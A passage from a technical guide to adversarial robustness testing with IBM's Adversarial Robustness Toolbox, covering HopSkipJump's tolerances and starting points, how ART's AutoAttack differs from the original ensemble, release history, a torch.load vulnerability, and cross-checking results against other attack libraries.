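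```

The code attacks only the rows that the forest classifies correctly, which saves queries. It then multiplies clean accuracy by the share of those rows that survive at each budget. It checks the budget with `distance <= eps`. For an XGBoost model, the tester replaces `SklearnClassifier` with ART's `XGBoostClassifier` and specifies the number of features and classes.

The code gives failed attacks an infinite distance. Otherwise, a row that the attack returned unchanged would have a distance of zero and look like the easiest to attack.

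### How the implementation differs from the paper

ART's documentation does not give HopSkipJump's search tolerance, so the details below come from Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*, which has the same main arguments and defaults as ART. ART's code probably works in much the same way, but a tester who depends on these details should confirm them in the installed version of ART.

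For an input with n features, Holistic AI's code stops the binary search at

0.01/√n for ℓ2 and 0.01/n for ℓ∞.

Chen and colleagues' paper gives n^(−3/2) and n^(−2). The table compares the ℓ2 values, which are fractions of the line between the original input and the wrong-label input.

| Features | Tolerance in the paper | Queries | Tolerance in the code | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (small table) | 0.019 | 6 | 0.0027 | 9 |
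| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.0000059 | 18 | 0.00018 | 13 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 0.000000017 | 26 | 0.000026 | 16 |

The code's tolerance is 0.01n times the paper's, where n is the number of input features, so it is stricter for inputs with fewer than 100 features and looser for larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the code's tolerance is about 31 times the paper's, but the search still stops within 0.018% of the line's length.

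The probe length changes by the same factor. After the first iteration, the code makes each probe 1% of the current distance instead of 1/n of it. A random probe of this length typically moves perpendicular to a flat boundary by about 0.01/√n of that distance, which still matches the search tolerance. Holistic AI attributes its probe-length rule to the original authors' released code.

For a tree ensemble with 14 columns, this makes the probes about seven times shorter than in the paper. Shorter probes are even less likely to reach another threshold closer to the original row, so trying several starting points is more important.

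A larger difference appears at the end of the run. In Holistic AI's code, each iteration searches for the boundary and then steps away from it, and the attack returns the point after the last step. After 50 iterations, that step can be as long as 1/√50, or 14%, of the distance from the original to the boundary point. A step of that length directly away from the original adds 14% to the reported distance. After ten iterations, the step can add 32%. The extra binary search in the example removes this added distance and does no harm if ART's version already returns a boundary point.

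### Starting points and query limits

To find a starting point, Holistic AI's code tries up to init_size random inputs, drawing each feature uniformly from the valid range. If none has a different label from the original input, it returns the original unchanged. The paper instead gradually mixes noise into the original.

The random search can fail for classifiers that rarely predict one class. Suppose a fraud model labels 1% of random rows as fraud. For a row that it labels as legitimate, 100 attempts all fail about 37% of the time, or about 90% of the time if the model labels only 0.1% of random rows as fraud. The tester can avoid this by using the x_adv_init argument to give each row a starting point, such as a training row that the model labels as fraud. The tester can also restart the attack from different starting rows.

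In HopSkipJump, max_eval limits the number of probes in a single iteration, not the total number of queries. With the default settings, no iteration uses more than about 707 probes, so the limit of 10,000 never takes effect. A tester can limit a run to about 5,000 queries by reducing max_iter to 16.

To see whether the distance is still falling, the tester can run the attack ten iterations at a time and plot the median distance after each stage. To continue from the previous stage, the tester passes its results to generate() as x_adv_init and sets resume=True.

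### ART's AutoAttack is a different ensemble

ART has a class called AutoAttack, but its documentation lists different attacks from the ensemble that Croce and Hein introduced.

| Original AutoAttack | ART's documented default |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | Auto-PGD with the DLR loss |
| FAB | DeepFool |
| Square Attack | Square Attack |
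| – | PGD |

By default, ART's DLR attack is untargeted, so it does not try each wrong class separately and can miss errors that the original ensemble finds. ART's DeepFool is also a weak substitute for FAB in an ℓ∞ test, because it has no norm argument and its standard step minimises the ℓ2 distance.

Adding ordinary PGD is unlikely to make up for these differences. A robust accuracy from ART's AutoAttack should therefore not be compared directly with a figure from RobustBench, which uses the original ensemble.

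Setting targeted=True adds attacks aimed at every wrong class. That means nine target classes on CIFAR-10, as in the original ensemble, but 999 on ImageNet, which takes far more computation. The tester can replace the default list through the attacks argument, and a report should state which attacks the list contained. The defaults are again eps=0.3 and eps_step=0.1, so a test at 8/255 needs different values for both.

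### Releases and maintenance

In June 2026, the latest release of *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* listed on pepy.tech was version 1.20.1, released almost a year earlier on 7 July 2025. OpenTrain records a change to the source code on 12 December 2025, so the project was still active after that release.

Version 1.20.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the tools and attacks that existed only for them, according to the release notes copied in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Older examples that use either framework may therefore not run on the current version, although the toolbox's documentation still lists both. Recording the installed version with each result makes such changes easier to trace.

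NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (12 May 2026) describes a vulnerability in ART through version 1.20.1. It affects a component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine learning pipelines. The component loads model weights with PyTorch's torch.load() but does not set weights_only=True, which would restrict what the file can contain. An attacker who can replace the model file, or make the pipeline load a different one, can therefore run code on the machine.

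Averlon's *CVE-2026-31229* rates the vulnerability as critical, at 9.8 out of 10, but NIST had not yet scored it. The two examples above do not use the Kubeflow component. Anyone who uses it should add the missing argument to the code and load model files only from storage that untrusted users cannot change. Robustness testers often download other people's models, so they should take the same care with their own calls to torch.load().

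### Cross-checking with another library

AttackBench found differences between libraries, so testing with a second one can reveal whether a high robust accuracy comes from the model or from the attack code. Bugs also appear in established code. The release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.19.1* list a fix for ART's PyTorch version of PGD, which had failed to move some data to the right device, such as a graphics card. That bug would more likely stop a test than distort its result, but other errors may be less obvious.

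Several libraries are suitable for comparison.

- Torchattacks provides attacks for PyTorch models. Its PGD defaults to a budget of 8/255, ten steps of 2/255 and a random start.
- CleverHans has a PGD class that can run either the basic iterative method or Mądry and colleagues' version with a random start.
- Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* describes label-only attacks, including one that moves each feature separately back towards its original value.
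- SecML-Torch provides PGD by calling another package, Adversarial Library, as SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_pgd* shows.

Both attacks should use the same norm, budget, step size, number of steps, starts and loss, because the defaults differ widely. ART's default PGD has almost ten times the budget of Torchattacks' default, takes ten times as many steps and starts from the original input.

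If the two robust accuracies still differ by more than random starts could explain, the tester can save the adversarial examples from the stronger attack and classify them in PyTorch without either library. Any misclassified example within the budget and the valid range is a real failure that the weaker attack missed.
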